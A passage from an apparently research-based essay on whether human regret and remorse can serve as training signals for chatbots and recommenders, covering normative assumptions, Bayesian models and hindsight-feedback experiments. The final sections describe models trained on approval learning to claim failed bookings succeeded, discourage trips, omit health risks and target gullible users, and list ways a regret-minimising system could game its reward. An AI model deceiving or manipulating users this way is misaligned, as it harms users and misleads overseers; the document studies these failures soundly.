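Watching the sender for longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the system knows what they would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because the absurd explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour, while a realistic one must also specify how strongly each bias affects each choice. Any realistic explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and plans against those wants.

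In theory, whatever a system does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour would give the system technical regret of at least half the maximum possible.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) raises a separate problem that would remain even if people were perfectly rational. Choices show how someone ranks outcomes overall, but not the individual rewards that produced the ranking. A system that sees someone choose a flat near their friends over one by the sea can infer that they preferred it, but not how much they like the sea.

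Yet people judge each other's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and a system that infers values from regret would need some too.

### The sword and the phone

In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong proposes one such assumption, that people's feelings and expressions of regret contain true information about their reward.

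In his example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and then says either that they are happy with the gift or that they are unhappy. Their reward depends on four numbers:

- α is how much more they want the sword than the phone.
- β is how much they like saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever they received.
- γ is how much extra they like saying it after getting the sword.
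- δ is how much extra they like saying it after getting the phone.

Suppose they say they are happy with the sword but unhappy with the phone. If they are rational, β + γ must be at least zero and β + δ at most zero. But α could be anything, because chance decided which gift they got. Someone who hated swords but enjoyed praising them would say the same things. The normative assumption rules out a negative α, because if what they say about the gift is true, they want the sword at least as much as the phone.

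The assumption still doesn't rule out an "anti-rational" planner, who always does the opposite of what would serve their goals. Such a person could want the sword and want to lie about it, but tell the truth because lying would serve their goals.

Armstrong's remedy is to let the person influence which gift they get. If they say they wanted the sword, they are probably rational if they tried to get it and probably irrational if they tried to avoid it. They could also be rational about gifts and irrational about speech, or the reverse, but these explanations are more complicated, so over many repetitions a preference for simplicity would start to count against them. Letting the person act also makes the scenario a better example of regret, because someone who gets a phone purely by chance has made no choice and feels something closer to disappointment.

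Armstrong is only partly satisfied with the assumption, because what people say depends on the context. Someone might praise a present because a beloved but formal relative has just given it to them. If the assumption needs a long list of exceptions, the sensible explanation is no longer simple, and the system again struggles to separate biases from values. He suggests asking people which expressions of regret are likely to be genuine. But in a follow-up, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, he points out that people can also mislead when they answer such questions. He would first train a system to recognise the main human emotions, then have it use these to interpret what people say.

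A commenter on the original proposal imagined someone with "hyperregret disorder", who regrets every choice. An observer could learn nothing about this person's preferences from their regret over any one choice.

Armstrong also treats normative assumptions as part of the definition of what a person values, rather than as a way of discovering it. This is hard to accept for regret, because Huckleberry Finn's guilt over helping Jim escape would then partly define his values, even though it seems to misrepresent them. It is safer to treat regret as evidence, which can be strong, weak or misleading.

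### A model of reported regret

Whether someone says they regret an act depends on at least five things: what they value, what they believe happened, how lucky they were, how readily they feel regret, and who is listening. Let *v* be the value in question, *E* the expression of regret, and *c* the other four things, which we can call the circumstances. If the circumstances don't themselves depend on the value, Bayes' rule gives

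$$\frac{P(v \mid E,c)}{P(\text{not } v \mid E,c)} = \frac{P(v)}{P(\text{not } v)} \times \frac{P(E \mid v,c)}{P(E \mid \text{not } v,c)}$$

The last fraction measures how informative the regret is. A system learns from an expression of regret only to the extent that people who hold the value would express that regret more often than people who don't.

Suppose a man tells a friend that he loved her first novel, though he didn't. A system initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to his valuing honesty over tact. In one version, the friend never finds out about the lie. In the other, she finds out and angrily confronts him in front of other people.

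| | Chance of regret if he values honesty more | Chance of regret if he values tact more | Probability he values honesty more, if he expresses regret | The same, if he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private white lie | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Angry public exposure | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

Exposure makes regret more common but much less informative. Almost anyone would be sorry after being found out, including a tactful man who is sorry only that his friend got hurt. So in these cases the system learns more from a lack of regret than from regret.

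A system that ignored the circumstances would soon become overconfident. If it saw the man regret five exposed lies and treated them all as private, it would assign a 97% probability to the hypothesis that he values honesty more. The correct figures would give only 66%, assuming the five reports are independent.

But reports from one person are rarely independent, because the same temperament affects them all. Suppose a quarter of people express regret after 90% of their white lies, whatever they value. Among everyone else, those who value honesty more regret half their white lies, and those who value tact more regret a tenth. These figures average out to the 0.6 and 0.3 in the table, so one expression of regret still gives a probability of 0.67 that the man values honesty more. A second expression lowers that probability slightly, to 0.65, because he is now more likely to be someone who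 regrets nearly all his white lies whatever he values.

The system would learn more from something the man doesn't regret. Suppose the people who regret most of their lies also regret 90% of their blunt remarks. Among the rest, those who value honesty more regret 10% of their blunt remarks, and those who value tact more regret 50%. If the man regrets a white lie but not a blunt remark, the probability that he values honesty more rises to 0.86. So the system can learn even from a very regretful person if it compares their regrets with each other.

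The figures are hard to obtain because researchers can't measure how often honest people regret a white lie without already knowing who values honesty. If the 0.6 and 0.3 were swapped, 45% of people would still express regret, but the man's regret would be evidence that he preferred tact. Reports of regret alone can't show which order is right, so the model still needs a normative assumption, such as that people who value honesty regret lying more. That assumption is very plausible, and researchers could partly check it against other evidence, such as how people behave when lying would benefit them.

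### Words, returns and repairs

People express most regret to chatbots in words, which are detailed but easy to misread. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts. The 27 available labels included remorse, but not regret, guilt or shame. Other people and five language models from 2023 and 2024 then labelled the same posts. The researchers scored these labels from 0 to 1, rewarding emotions the writer had reported and penalising any others. The models scored 0.40, people who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and people who differed from the writer scored 0.28.

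Models and people were best at identifying a writer's emotion when the writer named it or used a phrase like "thank you". The models also detected emotion too often. Writers marked about 6% of their posts as expressing none, but the models marked only 0.1%. A similar system might detect remorse in someone who was just describing what happened.

Speech may be easier to interpret when the subject matters to the speaker. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested whether models could predict how speakers rated their own feelings during unscripted monologues. On a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the predictions scored about 0.3 for how positive or negative speakers felt and close to zero for how calm or excited they felt. For the most personally significant monologues, the positive-or-negative score reached 0.8, though the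 significance labels came from a language model. This is encouraging because most serious regrets are personally significant. But knowing that a speaker feels bad doesn't show whether they regret the message or are still angry with the friend.

Actions usually take more effort than words, so they can be better evidence of regret. Liang and colleagues, for example, use returned purchases in one of their training experiments. But a customer may return a sensibly chosen coat because it doesn't fit, or regret a coat but keep it because the queue at the post office is too long. A system that counted only returns would miss most regret over cheap goods and all regret over things nobody can return, such as messages.

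Attempts to repair harm add information about the people affected. Someone who apologises and replaces what they broke shows that they know who was harmed and roughly how badly. But an ashamed person may do this mostly to improve how others see them, and someone who does nothing may simply believe that contacting the person they harmed would make things worse.

### Reading regret from faces and bodies

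A system that could read regret from a person's face wouldn't need to ask about it. Models identify emotions fairly well in standard sets of photographs. EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* reports that GPT-4o identified the emotion in 86% of the pictures in one widely used set, about as well as people do. The analyst firm AIMultiple found that models available in 2026 scored between 51% and 67% on a different set of 70 photographs, with no measurable improvement in seven months.

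Faces in everyday life are harder to read. *A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions* (2026) tested a popular commercial program on 250 videos of people reacting naturally, mostly to film clips. The program chose the right one of five emotions 34% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It recognised 94% of the happy faces but only 14% of the sad ones, and only 36% of the faces it labelled happy were actually happy. Regret was not among the five emotions, but the program would probably misread someone who smiled in embarrassment while admitting a mistake.

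General-purpose models have had similar trouble with video. *MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on about 6,500 clips, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised 39% of the emotions. A specialised model described in *Emotion-LLaMAv2 and MMEVerse* (2026) later beat every model it was compared with on this benchmark.

Smartwatches are no better at measuring feelings. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared students' reports of their own stress with readings from their watches. The study had nearly 800 participants, according to The Star's *Smartwatches may be getting your stress levels wrong, study finds* (2025), and for most of them the reports and readings had "very weak to no associations". *Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from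 Wearables* (Ungaro, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) followed 39 adults for three months. Overnight variation in their heartbeat, which many devices use to estimate stress, was almost the same whether or not they said they were stressed. *Assessing Minority Stress and Physiological Response Through Ecological Momentary Assessment and Sensors* reviews other studies that did find a link, though often a small one.

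Even an accurate measure of stress wouldn't show what the person wishes they had done instead. In the social media study by Ahmed and colleagues, watch data barely improved predictions of regret. For now, developers who want to know whether someone regrets a message should ask them, and use the person's face or pulse at most to decide when to ask.

### Sincere and performed remorse

People often have reasons to express remorse that they don't feel. Almost anyone would apologize when facing sentencing for theft, or when their wrongdoing is exposed in front of friends, so an apology in those situations is weaker evidence of remorse. It is better evidence when the person has nothing to gain from apologizing, or loses something by apologizing.

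Convincingly faked remorse may look more genuine than real remorse. *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions* reports that people recognised negative emotions better than positive ones when the expressions were posed, but worse when they were spontaneous. The studies were not about remorse, but if it follows the same pattern, a system trained on actors might rate a skilled liar as more remorseful than someone whose real remorse barely shows.

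Changed behaviour is a better but imperfect test of sincerity. *Theories of Regret*, a self-described work of armchair speculation, observes that people are often oddly unmotivated to avoid things they will predictably regret. A man who shouts at his children every evening and says he is sorry every night may be sincere each time. A system that dismissed his remorse because he keeps shouting would mistake poor self-control for lack of concern.

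Chatbots make written apologies harder to interpret, because the person apologising may not have written the words. A court case shows that people can mistake generated words for someone's real feelings. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) describes an Arizona hearing at which a dead man's family played an AI-generated video of him forgiving his killer. The judge called it genuine and treated the forgiveness as the victim's own. In September 2026 an appeals court overturned the sentence, because the victim's sister had imagined the words that the video presented as his. The court held that telling the judge the video was artificial did not solve this problem.

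The case was about forgiveness, but a learning system could make the same mistake about remorse. If a user asks a chatbot to draft an apology and sends it unchanged, the phrase "I am deeply ashamed" is evidence of how the chatbot writes. The user's request and any edits they make to the draft are much better evidence of what they feel. Developers should therefore exclude chatbot-written text from any data they use to measure remorse.

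### How to ask about regret

A single question such as "Do you regret it?" mixes together most of the factors in the model. Asking about the outcome and the choice in two questions would separate some of them. A chatbot could ask "Are you happy with how it turned out?" and then "Knowing only what you knew then, would you do the same again?"

| | Would do the same again | Would choose differently |
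|---|---|---|
| Happy with the result | The choice probably suited them | They may have taken a bad risk and been lucky |
| Unhappy with the result | They were unlucky, or accepted a cost | They probably made a mistake |

Hindsight bias makes it hard for senders to recall accurately what they knew when they sent a message, so it helps to ask them in advance. If a sender says before sending it that they expect an apology in return, the chatbot can remind them of this the next day. The chatbot can then distinguish a sender who misjudged the friend from one who expected the message to hurt the friend and now wishes they hadn't sent it.

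People may also need help to think about a choice in parts. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to judge delivery routes by technical regret, they introduced the parts of the calculation one at a time and gave feedback on practice answers. They then asked people which route had the highest possible final score, rather than which one they preferred. Users won't take a training course before rating a chatbot, but they can answer two or three short questions in order. Giving feedback on their answers would be riskier with personal choices, since nobody can mark an answer about a friendship as correct without imposing their own values.

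A chatbot should also show people the option they didn't take. Otherwise they may report too little or too much regret, as with the bet that some people never saw played out. For a message, the chatbot can simply show the milder draft beside the one the person sent and ask which they would send now. It shouldn't invent the friend's reply to the milder draft, because it doesn't know what the friend would have said.

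Finally, the system should ask more than once, varying the order of the questions so developers can see whether the answers change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that the order of questions affects how people describe their own values. The system should also ask in private. It should ask about choices the person is happy with as well as ones they may regret, so that it can tell someone who regrets one lie from someone who regrets everything.

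The right follow-up question can recover much of the information about a person's values that an awkward situation obscures. After the man's public exposure, his regret raised the probability that he values honesty over tact to only 0.53. Suppose the chatbot asks whether he would still wish he had told the truth if his friend had never found out. Suppose also that 70% of people in his position who value honesty more would say yes, compared with 20% of those who value tact more. If he says yes, the probability rises to 0.80. If he says no, it falls to 0.30, and a chatbot helping him write to another novelist friend should probably suggest something kind that is also true.

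## Experiments comparing immediate approval with later judgement

Premise 3 is that regret and remorse carry information that immediate approval lacks. Several research teams have come close to testing this by having people judge the same advice when they receive it and again once they know more about how it turned out. Most of these experiments collected hindsight feedback without asking about feelings, so they can show whether a later, better-informed judgement is worth waiting for, but not whether regret adds anything to it.

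### Training a chatbot on simulated consequences

Liang and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. They tried it on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution and have three to choose from. The chatbot can see each television's features, but the customer has to ask about them. Collecting one piece of feedback takes four steps:

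1. The customer asks which televisions have 8K resolution and what they cost, and the chatbot answers.
2. The customer buys one of the televisions or leaves without buying.
3. A simulator works out what happens next, for example that the television arrives and does not have 8K resolution.
4. A judge who knows about both the conversation and the outcome compares this visit with a visit to another shop and chooses the better service.

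For comparison, the researchers trained chatbots with ordinary RLHF, which skips the third step. The judge therefore chooses before learning whether the television was suitable.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the simulator and the judge, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice, so no people took part in the training. The researchers then measured the simulated customers' satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, and their "true utility", meaning how well they had actually done. True utility was −1 for buying something unsuitable, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying something suitable, with a lower score if a cheaper product would also have been suitable.

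One chatbot trained on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction score of 0.97, close to the maximum, but its customers' true utility averaged −0.71. A version trained with RLHS scored only 0.41 for satisfaction, but its customers' true utility averaged 0.18.

The researchers' examples show how a chatbot can please customers while serving them badly. In one, a customer wanted a television that could play 3D films, but the listing for the cheapest model, at $953, did not mention 3D. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that the model could play 3D films, and the customer bought it. An RLHS chatbot said that the listing did not specify this and recommended a suitable television at $1,475.

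### Why the simulator must not see the advice

When people rate advice on the spot, they rely on beliefs that the chatbot helped to form. RLHS replaces those beliefs with the simulator's:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\,[\,EU(s,z)\,]$$

As in the formula for foresight value, *s* is a possible state of the world, *z* is the person's state of mind after the conversation, and *EU* is how well things can be expected to go for them. The new term, *w*, is the information the simulator has. The chatbot's words can still change *z*, and therefore what the customer buys, but they can't change *w*, because developers leave the conversation out of the simulator's instructions. The simulator still needs information about which television the customer bought.

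Suppose a listing doesn't specify a television's resolution, and 30% of such televisions have 8K. A suitable purchase is worth 1 to the customer and an unsuitable one −1.

| What the chatbot does | Chance of 8K, as the customer sees it | What the customer does | Value the customer expects | Average value after the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that it doesn't know | 30% | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
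| Says that it almost certainly has 8K | 90% | Buys | 0.8 | −0.4 |

Exaggerating raises a chatbot's reward by 0.8 when it is trained on the customer's expectations, but lowers it by 0.4 when it is trained on simulated outcomes, because 70% of the simulated televisions lack 8K regardless of what the chatbot says.

The simulator can be wrong without bringing back the incentive to exaggerate. If it simulated 60% of these televisions as having 8K, a purchase would appear to be worth 0.2, and training would reward the chatbot for selling them. That would be bad advice, but the chatbot couldn't increase the reward for a sale by making bigger claims. Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by replacing the large model with a copy of the small chatbot they were training. The customers' true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

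A simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that the more of the future a judge sees, the closer their verdict comes to that of a judge who sees all of it, provided that later events count for less. Suppose each step counts 10% less than the step before, and the best and worst possible steps differ by one point. Two courses of action could then differ by at most 10 points over the whole future. The unseen part could still account for 3.1 of those points after 10 simulated steps, but for less than 0.05 after 50. A few steps may be enough to judge a television, but not a quarrel that two friends make up a year later.

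Under this method, the judge still takes the conversation into account, so a warm, flattering chatbot might get a slightly better verdict than a curt one after the same purchase. But a chatbot can't get a better verdict by making the purchase sound better than it was.

### Two hundred people in a mock shop

Liang and colleagues then tested two of their chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person entered a mock shop with an assigned requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features they couldn't see. They could ask a chatbot about the feature or the price before deciding whether to buy. Half the participants used a chatbot trained with RLHF, and half used one trained with RLHS.

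Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy a product. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, while people who had bought nothing received no new information. Everyone then rated the chatbot again. Lastly, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
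| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings might have released the chatbot trained with RLHF, which was only 0.05 points ahead. After the outcome, that chatbot's rating fell by more than a point, while the other's hardly changed.

Immediate ratings were sometimes informative. Among people who used the RLHS chatbot, those who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have done better, but there was no clear link among people who used the RLHF chatbot. This fits the idea that approval is informative as long as the system is honest, and becomes less informative when training rewards the system for raising approval.

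The experiment showed that people can recognise bad advice once they know the relevant fact, but it provides little evidence about regret as a feeling. Someone told to buy an 8K television who returns one without 8K is following instructions, and may feel nothing. The purchases were imaginary, and most participants finished in about five minutes. The researchers also set the requirement, so the experiment couldn't reveal anything about what participants valued.

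Whether a language model can stand in for those people is less certain. Liang and colleagues checked their judge against human participants in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each, and it agreed with the majority every time. But a judge that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 20 attempts. The scenarios were also simple choices between shops. For a harsh message, a simulator would have to guess how a particular friend would react, and a judge would have to decide how much the friendship mattered to the sender.

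### A satisfied customer who overpaid

Hindsight can miss some mistakes, as Liang and colleagues illustrate with a customer shopping for a dishwasher. The customer wanted the cheapest model with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $950 and one at $770. A chatbot trained with RLHS told the customer that only the $950 model had them, and the customer bought it.

The dishwasher had adjustable racks, so nothing about the outcome would have disappointed the customer. But the purchase scored only 0.81 on the researchers' measure, because another suitable model cost $180 less. The training had used "partial" hindsight, in which the judge learns how the chosen product turned out but not how the others would have done. The researchers also tested "oracle" hindsight, which gives the judge both pieces of information.

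A customer who never hears about the cheaper dishwasher has no reason to regret the purchase either, so asking how they felt about it would not have exposed the mistake. Showing them the price list would have exposed it.

### Asking the same people two days later

In the mock shop, advice, purchase and outcome all happened within a few minutes. Gebreegziabher and colleagues tried to capture later judgements in everyday life with BITE, a browser extension that detects when someone is talking to a chatbot about a topic such as shopping, travel or homework. It asks the person to rate the conversation straight away. If they later receive an email that resembles the conversation, the extension shows them the original exchange and asks them to rate it again.

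Over two weeks, BITE recorded 182 conversations from its eight users, who gave 71 of them a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first.

| What people rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
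| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a change at least this large if people's opinions had not really shifted. Researchers usually call a result significant if *p* is below .05, and only the change in trust meets that threshold, narrowly. With five independent tests, there would be about a 23% chance of at least one such result even if nothing had changed. Still, every average moved in the unfavourable direction, as one would expect if immediate ratings are too generous.

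Interviews suggested what had changed people's minds. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed. Another followed a recipe that had looked fine on screen, but needed help from YouTube and ended up with less food than expected. Some participants revised their judgements upward. One read several research papers after discussing a school project with a chatbot and decided that its answer had been more accurate and relevant than it first seemed.

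In these cases people had learned something, and time alone would not have had the same effect. Regret isn't needed to explain the effect in any of them. The person who passed on the wrong policy may well have been embarrassed, but the colleague supplied the information that corrected the rating.

The study has other limits. About 69% of the conversations were about homework. An email about a related topic doesn't show that the person acted on the chatbot's advice. The repeated questions may have made participants more critical, as one of them reported. The researchers say they can't tell whether people revised their ratings because of better judgement, changed expectations or hindsight bias.

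### False beliefs that nobody regrets

Sharma and colleagues had far more data but couldn't question the users. Their main sample contained 1.5 million conversations, and they studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

| Conversations in the rated sample | Approval compared with average | How users typically reacted |
|---|---|---|
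| Moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions | Above | Usually accepted the advice |
| Signs that users had acted against their values | Below | Often expressed regret |
| Signs that users had adopted false beliefs | Above | Mostly went on believing |

The last row is evidence against relying on regret to correct immediate approval. Some of these users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories with the chatbot's encouragement. They cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages or ended relationships, and then thanked the chatbot for opening their eyes. They had experienced some of the consequences but interpreted them through the false belief, so they saw nothing to regret.

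In the larger sample of 1.5 million conversations, signs of distorted action appeared in 0.018% (about 270) and signs of distorted belief in 0.048% (about 720). If most of the users in those 720 conversations also kept their beliefs, there were more unregretted false beliefs than distorted actions of every kind. A system that learned only from expressions of regret would then detect distorted actions but miss much of the more common problem of distorted belief.

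The low approval in the middle row is also less informative than it looks, because the researchers' classifiers used expressions of regret as one of the signs that someone had acted against their values. Conversations in which users complain about the chatbot's advice will get fewer thumbs-up. The classifiers would probably have missed any users who acted against their values but were content or never mentioned it, so the data can't show how often people who act against their values regret it.

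The researchers couldn't link conversations by the same person, so they couldn't compare a user's approval before an event with their approval afterwards. A thumbs-up also applies to the whole conversation, which may contain both good and bad advice. Anthropic says people tend to rate conversations that stand out as very helpful or very bad, so the rated sample probably contains too many of both.

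The researchers ran one experiment to test whether developers' training would encourage or discourage answers that win such approval. They wrote 360 prompts that tempted a model to take over the user's judgement, for instance by ruling on whether the user was right. A model wrote 32 answers to each, and the researchers selected those scored highest by a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting by these scores barely changed the share of answers that took over the user's judgement. Users' ratings might suggest a strong preference for such answers, which the reward model's scores neither reflected nor corrected for.

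### Regretted scrolling

Recommender systems, which choose the videos and posts people see, raise the same problem on a larger scale. Companies have often trained them on likes and watch time, which show what held people's attention. Researchers studying these systems have asked users directly about regret.

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, analysed a week of phone screenshots from 17 Android users. At the end of each day, participants reviewed their screenshots and marked the sessions they regretted. They were most likely to regret looking at posts recommended by an algorithm and reading comments. People who opened a social media app to message someone ended up doing something else more than 60% of the time, and regretted those sessions slightly more.

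A system trained on watch time would count much of this scrolling as a success, but people reported regretting it at the end of the day. Their reports therefore contain information that watch time doesn't. But they don't show that the recommendations caused the regret, since people may scroll through recommended posts mostly when they are tired or avoiding work.

Ahmed and colleagues asked for several judgements after each session, including regret and how meaningful the session felt. These two had a correlation of −0.18, so they shared only about 3% of their variance. A minute of silly videos at a bus stop, for example, can be meaningless without being regrettable. Random error in both ratings would make the overlap look smaller than it is, but regret was clearly distinct from a lack of meaning.

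Regret correlated much more strongly with whether people felt they had stayed longer than they intended (0.48), which accounts for about 23% of the variation in regret. A system could therefore get some of the same information by asking "Did you stay longer than you meant to?", without asking about feelings. The remaining variation might reflect other things people care about, such as sleep, since they regretted night-time sessions more, or it might reflect mood or careless answers. Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether regret helped to predict what people wanted from the app once their intentions were known.

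Most recommender research measures only the system's technical regret. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) instead defines regret as what the user loses by following a recommendation, though the user may never feel this loss either.

### What companies ask instead

Companies that survey their users mostly ask about satisfaction, and ask immediately. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey, shown while people watch short videos, that asks how well the video they just saw matches their interests. Meta's earlier rules for guessing people's interests were right about only 48.3% of the videos they identified as a match. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%, and Meta began to promote videos that the model predicted would interest people.

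In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, and engagement rose by 5.2%. The survey gave the system information that likes and watch time had not. But people answered it before they could know whether they would regret the time they spent, and a regretful user might complain about the increased engagement. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen if a later judgement favoured showing people less content.

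Later judgements are harder to collect than immediate ones. Even an immediate question interrupts people, and the survey described in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reached only about 0.5% of video views. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that very few readers on a research platform for news recommendations responded to its weekly surveys, and that hardly any published research follows how people's experience of a recommender changes over time.

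If a company can ask each user only one question a month, a question about regret is worth asking only if it is more useful than the questions it would replace.

### Does the feeling add anything to the facts?

Premise 3 combines two claims: that people judge advice better once they know what happened, and that their regret or remorse contains something more than that judgement.

The evidence for the first claim is good, at least for advice with quick and visible results. The mock shop provides the strongest support because the researchers controlled both the advice and what people learned. BITE provides weak support from outside the laboratory. Users who had acted on bad advice but still held false beliefs continued to approve of the advice, which shows that learning the truth caused the others to change their judgement.

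A system can use later information without measuring emotion. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that learns from the next message a user sends. Suppose someone asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a paragraph, and replies that they said yes or no only. The model recalculates how likely it would be to write each word of its answer, given that reply. Training then makes it less likely to use the words whose probability fell. The method works the same way whether the user is annoyed or calm. But it can learn only from what users know by their next message, which is usually too early for them to have seen the consequences of advice.

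None of these experiments tests the second claim. To support it, researchers would have to show that regret helps to predict what someone values even when the system already has their informed judgement. Suppose 100 people each send a friend a harsh message and say the next day that they should have sent the mild draft. Half care deeply about the friendship and half only a little. If 80% of those who care deeply feel strong regret, compared with 30% of the others, then 40 of the 55 people with strong regret care deeply. Learning that someone feels strong regret raises the probability that they care deeply from 50% to 73%.

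Regret adds information here because the system asked only which draft was better, not how much the difference mattered. If it had also asked people how much they would mind losing the friend, and their answers had separated the two groups, regret would have added no information. So the value of regret depends partly on how good the other questions are.

The case for using regret and remorse is stronger when developers don't know what to ask. Suppose the harsh message works, and the friend apologises. If asked whether the message achieved its purpose, the sender will say yes, and a simulator that predicts apologies will count it as a success. But the sender may still feel remorse for making the friend cry. Someone who volunteers "I got what I wanted and I feel awful" raises a consideration that nobody had thought to ask about. The users who returned to Claude to complain about messages they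 had sent also volunteered information that no survey had requested.

That is a reason to listen when people express regret, and perhaps to use it to write better questions, but not yet to prefer a regret score to an informed comparison of two drafts. Regret may also sometimes be a worse signal than a plain judgement, because it varies with temperament and with how easily the person can imagine an alternative.

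Researchers could test the second claim by getting three answers from the same people: a rating when the chatbot drafts a message, a choice between that draft and a milder one after the friend has replied, and a report of how much they regret what they sent. A month later, when everyone is calm, the researchers could ask them to choose between drafts for a similar situation. They could then check whether adding the regret reports to the other two answers improves predictions of that choice. They should skip the regret question for a random group, because asking it made players choose slightly worse trees in the fruit-picking game and might change these choices too.

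## What a system trained to reduce regret would learn to do

Premise 5 is that regret stays informative when developers train a system to reduce it. A chatbot can reduce regret by helping people make better decisions, but also by keeping them from finding out what they missed or by persuading them that nothing went wrong. A training algorithm that uses only people's reports of regret will reward all three equally.

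### Ways to lower regret without helping anyone

Suppose a chatbot earns a reward whenever someone says that they don't regret a message it helped them with.

| How it could lower regret | What it might do | Observed or predicted? |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the forgone option | Offer a harsh draft and never mention that a milder one is possible | Observed in a related form |
| Steer people towards safe or customary choices | Talk people out of sending anything difficult | Partly observed |
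| Reassure people afterwards | Tell the sender that the friend will soon get over it | Predicted |
| Shift the blame | Tell the sender that the friend was oversensitive | Predicted |
| Change what the person values | Convince the sender that bluntness matters more than friendship | Mostly predicted |

The psychology of regret suggests that a system could reduce it by steering people toward safe options and never telling them how the riskier ones turned out, because they would then have nothing to compare their results with. Regret is also partly self-blame, so someone who sent a message that upset a friend would feel less of it if the system persuaded them that the friend had overreacted. If the system got them to stop caring about the friend, they would have little left to regret.

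Talking people out of acting may be the easiest strategy for the system to learn. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot for help with a difficult message. Sending it would improve a friendship for 70 of them, and the other 30 would regret it. If the chatbot persuades everyone to say nothing, the number of regretted messages falls from 30 to zero, but 70 friendships don't improve. Some people might regret their silence years later, but a company that only asks after a month would not find out.

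Reassurance makes regret less informative even when it doesn't change people's decisions. Suppose 100 people buy something on a chatbot's advice, 30 of the purchases are bad, and 24 of those 30 buyers regret them. Nobody regrets a good purchase. Of the 76 purchases without regret, 70 are good, or 92%. Now suppose the chatbot learns to reassure disappointed buyers so well that only 6 still feel regret. Then 94 purchases are without regret, and only 74% of them are good. Regret has fallen by three quarters although people bought the same things, and 18 people who made bad purchases no longer feel a reason to ask for a refund.

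### What models trained on approval have learned

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Their main model was small, had already had safety training, and rarely behaved badly at the start. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme.

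In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give the chatbot bad ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded, carry on as if it had never tried, or talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

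Later regret would catch only some of a chatbot's false claims about bookings. Someone who arrives at the airport without a ticket will regret trusting the chatbot, but someone who stayed home because it warned them about the weather will never learn that the booking failed, and may be grateful for the warning. Training on regret instead of immediate approval could therefore teach a chatbot to stop lying about bookings and start discouraging trips.

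In another setting, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoke. They made their choice and then rated the rest of the conversation. The researchers simulated users who enjoyed the harmful choice, and they acknowledge this was unrealistic. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. Users gave some of this feedback after they had acted, but a new smoker may have no regrets for twenty years. Waiting until people have acted to collect feedback therefore doesn't protect them if the harm comes later still.

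The models also learned whom to manipulate. In simulated conversations about personal problems, the researchers made 2% of users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and had them approve when it encouraged things like drug use. The trained model encouraged those users and gave appropriate advice to almost everyone else. It did this even when the users were not described as gullible.

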